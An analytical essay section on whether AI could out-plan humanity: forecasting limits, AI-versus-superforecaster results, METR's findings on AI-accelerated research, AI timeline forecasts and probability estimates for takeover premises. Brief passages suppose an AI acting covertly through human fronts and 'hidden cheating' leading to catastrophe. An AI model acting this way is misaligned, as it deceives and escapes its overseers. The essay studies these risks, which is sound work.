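The distinction between short-term and long-term jobs is less clear than the essay suggests. One reader pointed out that the mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a route to proving the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof, whereas many politicians plan only as far as the next election.

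### How much further a better forecaster can see

Barak and Edelman expect a small advantage mainly because skill has diminishing returns at long horizons. They illustrate this with weather. Detailed computer simulations beat simple methods over days to weeks, but their accuracy falls sharply with time. Eventually the best available forecast is a simple one, such as the average for the time of year, and more skill doesn't improve it.

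A little mathematics shows how severe this limit can be. Suppose a forecaster starts with a small error e₀ in measuring the present, and the error doubles every d days. Then

error after t days = e₀ × 2^(t/d)

If the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches E, it is useful for

T = d × log₂(E / e₀)

days. Making the first measurement a thousand times more accurate adds d × log₂(1,000), or about 10 doubling times. If errors double every two days, an assumption chosen for illustration, that is about 20 more days. Processes with slower error growth reward the same improvement much more:

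| Improvement in starting accuracy | Extra foresight if errors double every 2 days | Extra foresight if errors double every year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 7 days | 3.3 years |
| 1,000 times | 20 days | 10 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 40 days | 20 years |

The doctor's clinic depends on both kinds of process. A rumour about her could spread or die out within a week, but the number of elderly people in the town changes slowly enough for her to predict it years ahead.

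In the discussion of Barak and Edelman's essay, Vanessa Kosoy objected that they had misapplied chaos theory. She argued that systems that stay within fixed bounds often lose all trace of their starting state, but wealth and technology have kept growing for a long time and are nowhere near their physical limits, so a planner could work back from these slow trends to what to do this week. Barak replied that a simple rule captures the predictable part about as well as a complex one, and that the rest is noise. His reply works for forecasting total economic growth, which anyone can do by extending the past trend. It works less well for deciding which technology to develop, because a smooth trend in the total doesn't show which project will succeed.

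The weather comparison also leaves out that a planner, unlike a forecaster, can correct course. If errors double every two days, a deviation grows by about 41% a day, so a planner who removes 30% of it each day stops it growing without needing a long forecast. Correcting course helps any planner who gets news quickly and can respond, including the human chief executive. It helps the doctor much less because her news comes late.

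### What the scores of Swedish leaders show

Barak and Edelman's second line of evidence is about people. If processing information well were the key to long-term strategy, they argue, leaders should come from the top 0.1% on cognitive tests, about 3 standard deviations above average. They use figures that Dal Bó and colleagues took from Swedish army entrance tests for men:

| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (kronor) |
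|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675,000 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568,000 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530,000 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640,000 |

Chief executives of large companies earn three times as much as doctors but score lower on cognitive ability. Among chief executives, though, scores rise with the size of the company, as one would expect if cognitive ability helped.

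Paul Christiano thought this was the weakest part of the essay and that the data showed almost nothing. He argued that chief executives need a great deal of experience as well as ability, that the many kinds of ability are only loosely correlated, and that boards don't always pick the best person. If anything, he thought, the high pay of chief executives and their tendency to be unusually clever were evidence that ability matters. Edelman agreed that it might be the weakest part, and said that good evidence on how intelligence affects long-term strategy is very hard to find, which was a major source of his own doubt about the essay's thesis.

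Chief executives can have moderate cognitive scores even if more ability is useful at every level. Suppose, as an invented example, that success as a chief executive increases equally with each of 16 unrelated traits, one of them cognitive ability, and that companies choose the best one person in a thousand. Those people average 3.4 standard deviations above the mean on the combined score, but only 3.4/√16, or about 0.85, on each trait, which matches the Swedish figure for large companies.

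The same example also gives Barak and Edelman some support. A candidate 10 standard deviations above average in cognitive ability, and average in everything else, would have a combined score of 10/√16 = 2.5, which is still below that of a typical chief executive. Improving one trait while the others stay average raises the combined score surprisingly slowly. An AI needn't be average in the other traits, but a safety argument has to give a reason to think it isn't.

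### What happened to the claims about training

Barak and Edelman's other claims concern how developers would train AI, and some are now outdated. They wrote that reinforcement learning had achieved very limited success outside games and simple settings, but by 2026 companies were using it to train leading models in mathematics and programming.

They also argued that the learning signal fades exponentially as tasks get longer. If each step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, a system completes a 10-step task 35% of the time but a 100-step task only about once in 38,000 attempts, so it would almost never earn a reward to learn from. The arithmetic is right, but developers found ways around the problem. A model that has already learned a lot from text makes far fewer fatal mistakes, so it completes long tasks often enough to learn from them. Developers can also reward progress along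 the way. Christiano had pointed out in 2022 that language models already understood quite a lot about how events unfold over long periods, although they were trained only to predict the next word.

Another participant asked Barak whether he was predicting that AIs in, say, 2026 would be unable to work mostly on their own for long periods. He answered that such an AI would consist of pieces that each made progress people could understand, much as a self-driving car would cross America as a series of short trips. That answer has held up better, since the agents that can finish a week's programming still work in small steps and run tests as they go.

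Barak and Edelman also thought most of an AI's abilities would be fixed during training, because it would learn relatively little on the job. Epoch AI's board-game results fit this, since the models barely improved with practice. Reinforcement learning has worked best where a program can check the answer, which is where they expected AI to have its advantage. So their doubts about the method have held up less well than their forecast of where it would work best.

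### Seeing further than the opponent

In a contest, a planner only has to see further ahead than its opponent. If one navy can predict storms six days ahead and its enemy only five, it can choose a day for battle that the enemy doesn't know to prepare for. A twenty-day advantage would therefore be enormous in a contest, even though it looks small compared with a ten-year plan.

Small advantages can also add up. Suppose a planner has a 52% chance of winning each of 1,000 independent rounds. It should win about 520, with a standard deviation of

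√(1,000 × 0.52 × 0.48) ≈ 15.8

so finishing with 500 or fewer would take bad luck of more than one standard deviation. Its chance of winning most of the rounds is about 89%. Over 100 rounds the chance would be only 62%, and over 10,000 rounds the planner would be almost certain to come out ahead.

This depends heavily on the rounds being independent. If they come in 11 equal groups and everything in a group is won or lost together, the chance of winning most rounds is only about 55%. The decisions in real plans often succeed or fail together too. The doctor may make a thousand good decisions about appointments, supplies and staff, but they could all lose their value at once if the town's factory closes.

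Kosoy's broader objection to the essay's argument is that if the world were too chaotic for superior strategy to matter, business acumen and military genius would hardly exist. Barak answered that success comes from a match between talent and circumstances. For example, Steve Jobs made Apple enormously successful but failed at NeXT, and Abraham Lincoln might not have handled the Cold War well. Kosoy replied that one could say the same of a mathematician who proves a brilliant theorem in one field and achieves little in another, and that a large enough gap in talent still produces lopsided results.

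Barak's examples show that luck and fit matter a great deal among very able people. They can't show what would happen if the gap in ability were much larger, since no human contest has such a gap. The best available evidence on that question comes from measuring how well AI predicts the world.

### How AI forecasters compare with the best people

Forecasting is only part of planning, but Barak and Edelman expect it to be the part that limits long-term strategy. It is also easy to score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

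The usual human standard is the superforecaster, a person with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares superforecasters with AI systems on market questions, taken from prediction platforms, and dataset questions, drawn from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. As Epoch AI explains, models cannot have memorised the answers, because the events have not happened yet.

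The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that the best model in an earlier round scored 0.101 and superforecasters 0.081. The institute's later *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the gap at 0.017 and projected that AI would close it in November 2026. In July, ahead of that projection, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

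The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, so the institute has to adjust statistically for the different questions. The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids this by giving people and AI systems the same questions over the same period. Its Spring 2026 tournament matched a team of ten professional forecasters against the ten best bots on 99 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Metaculus combined each team's forecasts and scored the bots against the professionals, with zero meaning equal accuracy. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores so far:

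| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last two gaps are small enough to be chance. For Spring, the 95% interval runs from −4.87 to 2.37. The individual results favour people more strongly. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in Spring, and four did in Summer. Including weaker bots made the combined forecast worse. Averaging all 274 Summer bots gave a score of −12.08, far below that of the ten best.

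Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, Robert de Neufville (2026) reported that on 20 August a bot led the summer competition and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had written a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best people.

Some researchers think the claims of parity are premature. The review *AI forecasting in 2026*, written before the latest Metaculus results, concluded that nobody had tested such claims rigorously enough to rule out leaked answers or noise. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the matter, complained in *Not So Fast* that some of ForecastBench's market questions, such as whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo, are easy to answer from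 databases. Leaders more often need help with unfamiliar situations for which data are scarce.

*The copier line* reports that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than they would have by copying the market price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it. Matching superforecasters on those questions therefore doesn't show that an AI has information that the market price doesn't already reflect.

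### Forecasts years ahead and forecasts of one's own actions

These tournaments give little information about long horizons because their questions mostly resolve within weeks or months. A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* covered about a million questions on four platforms, with horizons from hours to years. Crowd forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026).

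This kind of match is called calibration, and a forecaster can achieve it while knowing very little. Suppose 30% of new clinics close within five years. Someone who gives every clinic a 30% chance of closing is perfectly calibrated without knowing which ones will close. Good calibration at long horizons is therefore compatible with Barak and Edelman's claim that everyone ends up using the same simple rule.

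In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely it was that the rate of colds in America would halve by 2040. One answered 7% and the other 8.8%, while a human superforecaster said 5–10%. Their agreement is reassuring about the AI's reasoning but can't show that any of the forecasts is right, and nobody can score them before 2040. Ten-year forecasts by the AI of 2026 likewise can't be tested until 2036, when that AI will be long out of date.

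A planner also needs to forecast the effects of her actions. The doctor needs to know how lowering her fees would change the chance that her clinic will be full next year, and knowing only the chance itself is of little use to her. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) distinguishes conditional forecasts, which give the chance of one event if another happens, from causal forecasts, which give the difference that an action makes. The two can lead to opposite conclusions about an action. If struggling clinics are the ones that cut their fees, then a clinic with lower fees is more likely to be empty, even though cutting fees attracts patients.

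About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions in November 2026, and they expected gradual improvement. One approach is to have an AI forecast every combination of the factors that matter and then compare cases that differ only in the action. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which is too many to ask of a person but would take an AI little compute.

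Nobody can rerun the real world to check a causal forecast, so the institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building a civilisation. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. This will let them measure causal forecasting directly, in a world with fixed rules.

Alexander reports that the top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, that year.

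### Whether people are already near the limit

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a general reason to expect AI to do little better than match people. They argue that human limitations matter as much as they do in chess for relatively few real-world tasks. In many others, they argue, chance limits what anyone can achieve, and people are already close to that limit. Astral Codex Ten quotes their two test cases, which are forecasting geopolitical events such as elections and persuading people to act against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at either task, particularly teams with simple automated tools.

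The Brier score makes the first claim precise. If an event has a true chance p and the forecast is f, then

expected score = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

No forecaster can remove the first term. For an event with a 30% chance, even a forecast of exactly 30% has an expected score of 0.21, and a forecast of 40% raises that only to 0.22. A small difference in score can therefore represent a meaningful difference in skill. If superforecasters had given the true chance every time, the old ForecastBench gap of 0.020 would mean that the best model was off by about 14 percentage points on a typical question (√0.020 ≈ 0.14).

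Nobody can observe the true chance of an event, so we can't tell whether a superforecaster's score of 0.081 is nearly all luck that no one can remove or whether a much better forecaster could halve it. Alexander says he has thought about this prediction of Narayanan and Kapoor's longer than any other without finding a decisive refutation. He proposes waiting to see how far AI improves. If it levels off at the level of the best human forecasters, that would support their view of other skills too. If it keeps improving, there was no ceiling at that level. In July 2026, he expected the answer to become fairly clear within a year and decisive within two.

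The prediction has held so far. The bots' scores rose from −20 to about zero within roughly a year and have not clearly passed zero. Two seasons near zero are consistent with AI having reached a ceiling, but also with AI being on its way past the professionals.

There is some evidence that forecasters can be more accurate than market prices. Good Judgment reports in *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) that its forecasters scored 0.086 on 16 races, against 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket (lower is better). These scores assume a Democratic win in Alaska, which was undecided, but the forecasters would also have led if the Republican had won there. However, in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, they gained by giving the Democrat a higher chance than Polymarket did. The races behaved more like a few large bets than 16 independent ones, so luck could explain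 the lead.

The prediction about persuasion has less evidence for or against it. Barak and Edelman shared the doubt, remarking that intelligence is of limited use in getting a bone from a dog or a toy from a child. One participant replied that people are much better than other dogs at getting a bone from a dog, because they can distract it or offer something it wants more. Kosoy pointed to the long record of manipulation in politics.

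Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the limits of persuasion, an AI might not need to persuade anyone to act against their own interests. Kosoy suggested that it could work through a human front, and that plenty of people would volunteer if the role brought them wealth and status. A landlord who signs a profitable lease with the doctor's system is acting in his own interests, whatever the system intends to do with the building.

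### How large the margin is over people with AI

Barak and Edelman's comparison between the two firms is the right one for assessing the margin premise, and the forecasting results mostly support their view. A forecasting bot is a short-term AI in their sense because it answers one question and receives a score. Alexander paid $8 for his forecast about colds and got it in five minutes. A human chief executive can therefore buy much the same foresight as the all-AI firm has, unless a developer keeps its best system to itself or the adviser is untrustworthy, which is the danger in Christiano's argument about short tasks.

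In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment argues for combining superforecasters with AI rather than choosing one or the other. That may be right now, but chess suggests it can stop being right. Barak and Edelman note that teams of a person and an engine consistently beat engines alone in the 1990s and 2000s. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the engines no longer needed human help.

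The human in the team can also reject good advice. Alexander asked the AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to agree a treaty to slow AI development, verified by monitoring data centres. His own movement was putting its money and energy into such a treaty. The two systems gave it a 1% and a 2.2% chance. He decided that they weren't good at this kind of question and carried on. He may well have been right, but he noticed that he had rejected the forecasters the first time their forecasts conflicted with his worldview. The all-AI firm would lose nothing this way, while the human firm would lose more from each refusal if the AI's advice became much better than human judgment.

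One participant asked how long a human with an AI advisor would remain different from an AI with a human attached. Barak replied that today's chief executives are seldom their companies' cleverest employees, yet they aren't mere attachments to their best engineers. He also thought that people choose leaders largely because they trust them, so an AI would have to be far better than a person before anyone chose it to lead. This preference for trusted leaders protects people only while they can tell which firms an AI is running.

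As of December 2026, there is no good evidence that AI plans better than capable people who use AI. On ordinary forecasting questions, AI does about as well as the best unaided people, and on the causal questions that planning requires, it probably does worse. An argument that assumes AI will have a large advantage therefore needs a reason to expect one later. Bots caught up quickly, which is a fair reason to take that possibility seriously, but it doesn't show how much better they will get.

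### When a small advantage pays

The payoff premise could be true even if the margin stays small, provided the planner can use its advantage often enough. Suppose it has a 52% chance of winning each of a series of even bets and stakes 4% of its money each time, the fraction that makes money grow fastest in the long run. Its typical wealth a little more than doubles after 1,000 bets and grows about 3,000-fold after 10,000. Making 10,000 bets takes 27 years at one a day, or about a year at 200 a week.

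The founder of an AI forecasting company told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. He said it could not do the same again, because it had already taken most of the easy money and competitors with similar systems were fighting over the rest.

Other plans allow far fewer attempts. A government can't fight a thousand independent wars, and the doctor will open only one clinic. Luck can then outweigh a modest difference in skill. A good planner can still improve its odds by declining contests it would probably lose, or by keeping enough money to survive bad luck.

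A reader of the essay argued that Barak and Edelman would have to show that no brilliant strategy could work, because an AI needs only one that does. They can't show that, and Edelman agreed that their argument should lower people's estimates of the chance of catastrophe but doesn't rule it out. But the possibility that such a strategy exists is no evidence that an AI would find it, or recognise it in advance among the many that would fail.

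The payoff premise is therefore well supported for plans made of many quick, separate decisions, such as trading, hacking or running experiments on computers. It is much weaker for a single long plan whose outcome depends on a few events that nobody can foresee. A safety argument that relies on the premise should show which kind of plan it involves by stating how often the system can act, how soon the system learns the result, and how quickly other people can adapt.

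## Putting a probability on the step

Nobody can yet observe an AI out-planning a government, so an argument that depends on this ability needs a forecast. Most forecasts start with something measurable in software or AI research and end with AI that is better than people at nearly everything. *METR Time Horizons* moves quickly from tenfold yearly growth in the length of software tasks AI can complete to a median of about three years until AGI. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, divides the move into milestones that readers can examine separately.

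### The milestones and the time between them

The group's current model dates from *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). In this model, AI first automates coding, then "research taste" (the judgement that picks promising experiments), and then improves itself rapidly. The group's forecasts refer to three milestones:

| Milestone | Test | Relevance to the step |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding | Mostly well-specified work |
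| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Includes open-ended choices, but in one field |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | Covers the breadth premise and much of the length premise |

None of these tests establishes the margin premise. The second explicitly compares AI with researchers who have no AI, and the third compares it with individual experts, not with organisations that use AI.

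AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* points out that coding is part of AI research, so superhuman coding cannot arrive after a fully superhuman researcher. This logic settles the order of the first two milestones but not the length of the gap between them.

The original model used METR's time horizons to predict when the Automated Coder would arrive. It estimated how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) AI would need to reach a chosen horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon would amount to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one would. Forecasters also disagree about whether the horizon will grow faster than exponentially, and the growth rate they assume can change the predicted date enormously.

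Forecasters therefore had to choose the missing number by judgement. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cut the required horizon from three years to one because a new AI model had impressed the forecaster. This removes 1.6 doublings, which at 110 days each brings the milestone forward by about six months.

By August, Lifland and colleagues preferred to use coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. They find how quickly the gain (uplift minus 1) doubles and extend that trend. Suppose, with invented numbers, that uplift is 1.5 and the gain doubles every six months. If full automation corresponds to an uplift of 9, the gain has to grow from 0.5 to 8, which takes four doublings, or two years. If it corresponds to an uplift of 17, the forecast is six months longer. Someone still has to choose which uplift counts as full automation,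 and the starting figure often comes from asking staff how much AI helps them. METR (2026) criticised one such survey at Anthropic for its small sample and its wording, and noted that people find it hard to answer these questions accurately.

Extrapolating revenue has the same problem. If AI companies' revenue of about $20 billion kept growing 4.1-fold a year, it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031, but it is unclear what level of revenue would count as AGI.

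### What METR found at Anthropic and Google found at home

The forecasts changed sharply in November 2026, after METR studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR staff worked there for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

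Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had understated its models' capabilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

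METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. METR also thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. New methods can speed up progress too. Epoch AI found that three of four capability measures had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

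Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's public account was also more reassuring than its private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company told the public that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while in the private version it gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

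By contrast, Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development, although AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. Decrypt (October 2026), in "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...", adds that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. A month later, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind said that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to "Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases" (The News International, November 2026).

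Both findings could be right, because a company can automate a great deal of coding without speeding up the whole process much. One participant in a discussion of an estimate by Thomas Kwa of METR argues that if researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, and that work is a strict bottleneck, even instant coding can at most double their output. The companies may also use AI differently. The bottom of METR's range, 1.1, would also be hard to distinguish from no acceleration. A forecast of when the first company will get there needs only one company to accelerate, but a claim about the whole industry should give weight to both reports.

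### The November forecast and its critics

Five days after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. (If AI accounts for 80% of a 90% speed-up, it adds 72%.) Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

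They then estimated the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much of its research work Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in software research uplift per point of ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
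| Keep only the runs of the full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

All the forecasters now think this milestone will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately and substantially slows AI development. They give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. These are overall judgements informed by the calculations, not the output of any single method.

The five methods agree fairly well, but most of them depend on data from one company, so they are not independent confirmations. Filtering the model keeps the runs that fit the surprising observation, but some of those runs may fit for the wrong reasons, and a model that gave the observation a probability below 4% may have left out something important. Lifland and colleagues looked for a mistake in the model and reached no firm conclusion. When they added the condition that AI had sped up progress only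 1.2-fold in May, the estimated arrival moved later.

The group's record includes errors in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. Their August model then greatly underestimated the speed-up in November. Publishing dated predictions and grading them is much better than making vague ones, but this record is a reason to expect more large revisions.

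The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the new forecast is moving in the right direction but goes too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that people have begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He also points out that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can change the date dramatically.

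### Whether AI researchers would build the missing abilities

Forecasters mostly get from the Superhuman AI Researcher to TED-AI by an argument Bostrom also used, that an AI good at AI research will build whatever abilities are missing. This argument has some support. TasteVal found that a 2026 model chose experiments more efficiently than strong human experts. A true Superhuman AI Researcher would also have some open-ended skill, because it would have to decide which questions are worth studying.

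METR's November tests included two tasks that need this kind of judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing useful evaluations is part of AI research, so poor judgement could delay the Superhuman AI Researcher as well as whatever comes after it.

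METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up covers well-specified tasks, so its implications for open-ended ones depend on what is holding them back. Suppose that a certain open-ended skill would take three more years to develop at the old pace. Let s be the share of that time that goes into research AI can speed up, and let k be the speed-up. If the rest of the time goes into waiting for results from the world, then

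time needed = 3 × (s/k + 1 − s)

If half the time is research and AI doubles its speed, the wait falls from 3 years to 2.25. With a tenfold speed-up it falls to 1.65 years, and no speed-up can bring it below 1.5. If research is 90% of the time, doubling its speed is enough to cut the wait to 1.65 years. These numbers are invented, but they show why it matters whether the missing skill depends on better algorithms or on experience that takes time to collect. In the example of the doctor's clinic, an AI might learn about hiring from millions of old personnel records in a week, but it would still have to wait to see whether the town's residents came back.

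The share s can change too. Research might produce good simulations of customers and officials, which would replace some of the waiting. Or companies might use their faster research to get even more out of tasks that a program can mark, and scores would then rise quickly while open-ended skills improved little. The evidence of December 2026 supports some spillover from faster progress on well-specified tasks to open-ended ones, but not the assumption that both will speed up equally. Experts disagree about how much to infer from such measurements, and METR (2025) ran a pilot forecasting study on that disagreement.

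### Sudden arrival, rapid change and the chance to check

In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Ben Garfinkel, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questions the huge jumps in a single system's abilities that classic arguments often involve. He separates two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that general systems will emerge suddenly, with little warning from weaker ones, and the second is that change will be rapid once general systems exist. General systems could emerge over twenty years and then transform the economy in two years, or they could appear suddenly but cost so much to run that little changed for years.

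METR's finding makes rapid change more plausible, but it doesn't show that a general system will appear without recognisable predecessors.

Garfinkel describes a gradual alternative in which AI can do more tasks each year, while individual systems become more general, more independent and able to pursue longer-term goals. By the time one system can do everything a person can, it may already be far better than people at most things, and it would share the world with many other advanced systems. There would be no single moment when narrow skill became broad superiority.

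People would have time to check the step. They could see whether a system that plans well in five fields also plans well in fifty, and whether it can run a project for a month before anyone relies on it for a year. Garfinkel adds that less serious failures would probably reveal safety problems before AI became powerful enough to make them catastrophic. He compares this with climate change, where seeing the problem coming hasn't solved it but has left people much better off than if the climate had changed overnight.

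Gradual progress is useful only if people check it. METR criticized an earlier Anthropic safety argument for overlooking the possibility of large acceleration before AI fully automated research. A company that waits for full automation before it worries would miss that stage. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such a warning gives people a chance to act while the risk is still low.

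Progress can also look sudden from outside when it is gradual inside a company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looks only at public models can see a single jump at Claude Mythos and little other change in pace. Including Anthropic's internal models shows a continuing acceleration instead. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

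The November forecast has gradual stages, but they may follow one another very quickly. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrived in July 2027 and TED-AI at the end of that year, they would be about six months apart. That is enough time to run two consecutive assessments as long as METR's, but not to test whether AI can carry out a year-long plan. Companies and governments would therefore need evidence on the length premise before the first milestone, or have to accept that they would not have it in time.

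### Multiplying the premises

A probability for the step can be built from its four premises. Each number has to be conditional, which means that it gives the chance of one premise if the previous ones are true:

P(step) = P(breadth) × P(length, given breadth) × P(margin, given both) × P(payoff, given all three)

Suppose someone believes that by 2035 these are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7. (All four numbers are invented.) The result is

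0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.30

Assuming the step means giving it a probability of 1, which is more than three times this person's figure, even though they think each premise is more likely true than false.

| Change to one premise | Probability of the step |
|---|---|
| None | 0.30 |
| Breadth rises from 0.9 to 1 | 0.34 |
| Length falls from 0.8 to 0.4 | 0.15 |
| Margin rises from 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.45 |
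| Margin falls from 0.6 to 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Payoff rises from 0.7 to 0.95 | 0.41 |

Good evidence about the margin premise could change this person's answer a lot, while proof of the breadth premise would hardly change it, because they already believed that premise. A fair contest between an AI and experts who have their own AI would therefore be more useful here than another list of proved theorems.

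The probability depends on the date. For the end of 2027, the same person might choose 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7, which gives about 0.11. Quoting 0.30 without the year could easily mislead a government that has to act in 2027.

Forecasts like the AI Futures Project's can supply only some of these numbers. TED-AI covers breadth and much of length, so its 35–65% could serve as the probability of the first two premises together. The probability that AI out-plans humanity also depends on margin and payoff. Multiplying by the invented 0.6 for margin and 0.7 for payoff would give the step a probability of 15–27% before 2028. Someone who expects TED-AI to appear first inside one company, with no equal outside it, should use a higher number for margin.

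### When many stages make an estimate too low

Multiplying the probabilities of many stages can make almost any outcome look unlikely. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. A 50% chance at each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance overall, but he won. Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy.

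One cause is forgetting that the stages are connected. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. In the fast case each of four premises has a 0.9 chance of being true, and in the slow case each has 0.3. Averaged over both cases, each premise has a probability of 0.6, and multiplying these gives 0.6⁴ = 0.13. The right answer is

0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.3⁴ = 0.33

which is two and a half times as high. If the first premise is true, progress is probably fast, so the others become more likely. The correct conditional probabilities are 0.6, 0.75, 0.84 and 0.88. Before giving a number for the margin premise, then, a forecaster should vividly imagine a system that already plans well across most fields for years at a time, and ask how people with AI tools would do against that system. Imagining a model of 2026 would give too low a number.

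Dividing an argument into too many parts causes another error, because people are reluctant to give probabilities close to 1. If someone splits a premise with a probability of 0.8 into five parts and gives each part 0.8, the premise's probability falls to 0.33. To keep it at 0.8, each part would need about 0.96. Using as few parts as possible helps, as does estimating the final result directly. If the direct estimate is 0.6 and the product of the parts is 0.1, at least one of them needs correcting.

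A list of stages can also leave out other routes to the same outcome. AI systems might cause a catastrophe without out-planning anybody, for example through the hidden cheating that Christiano described. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 20% if the step is true and 3% if it is false. With a probability of 0.30 for the step, the total is

0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.03 = 0.081

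or about 8%. An argument that counts only the route through the step gives 6%, and one that assumes the step gives 20%.

It is just as easy to estimate too high. A smooth story in which AI learns to code, then to do research, then to do everything else can feel more likely than any of its parts, and writing out the parts helps us notice this. Guarding against low estimates is not a reason to skip the calculation.

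### How much probability a precaution needs

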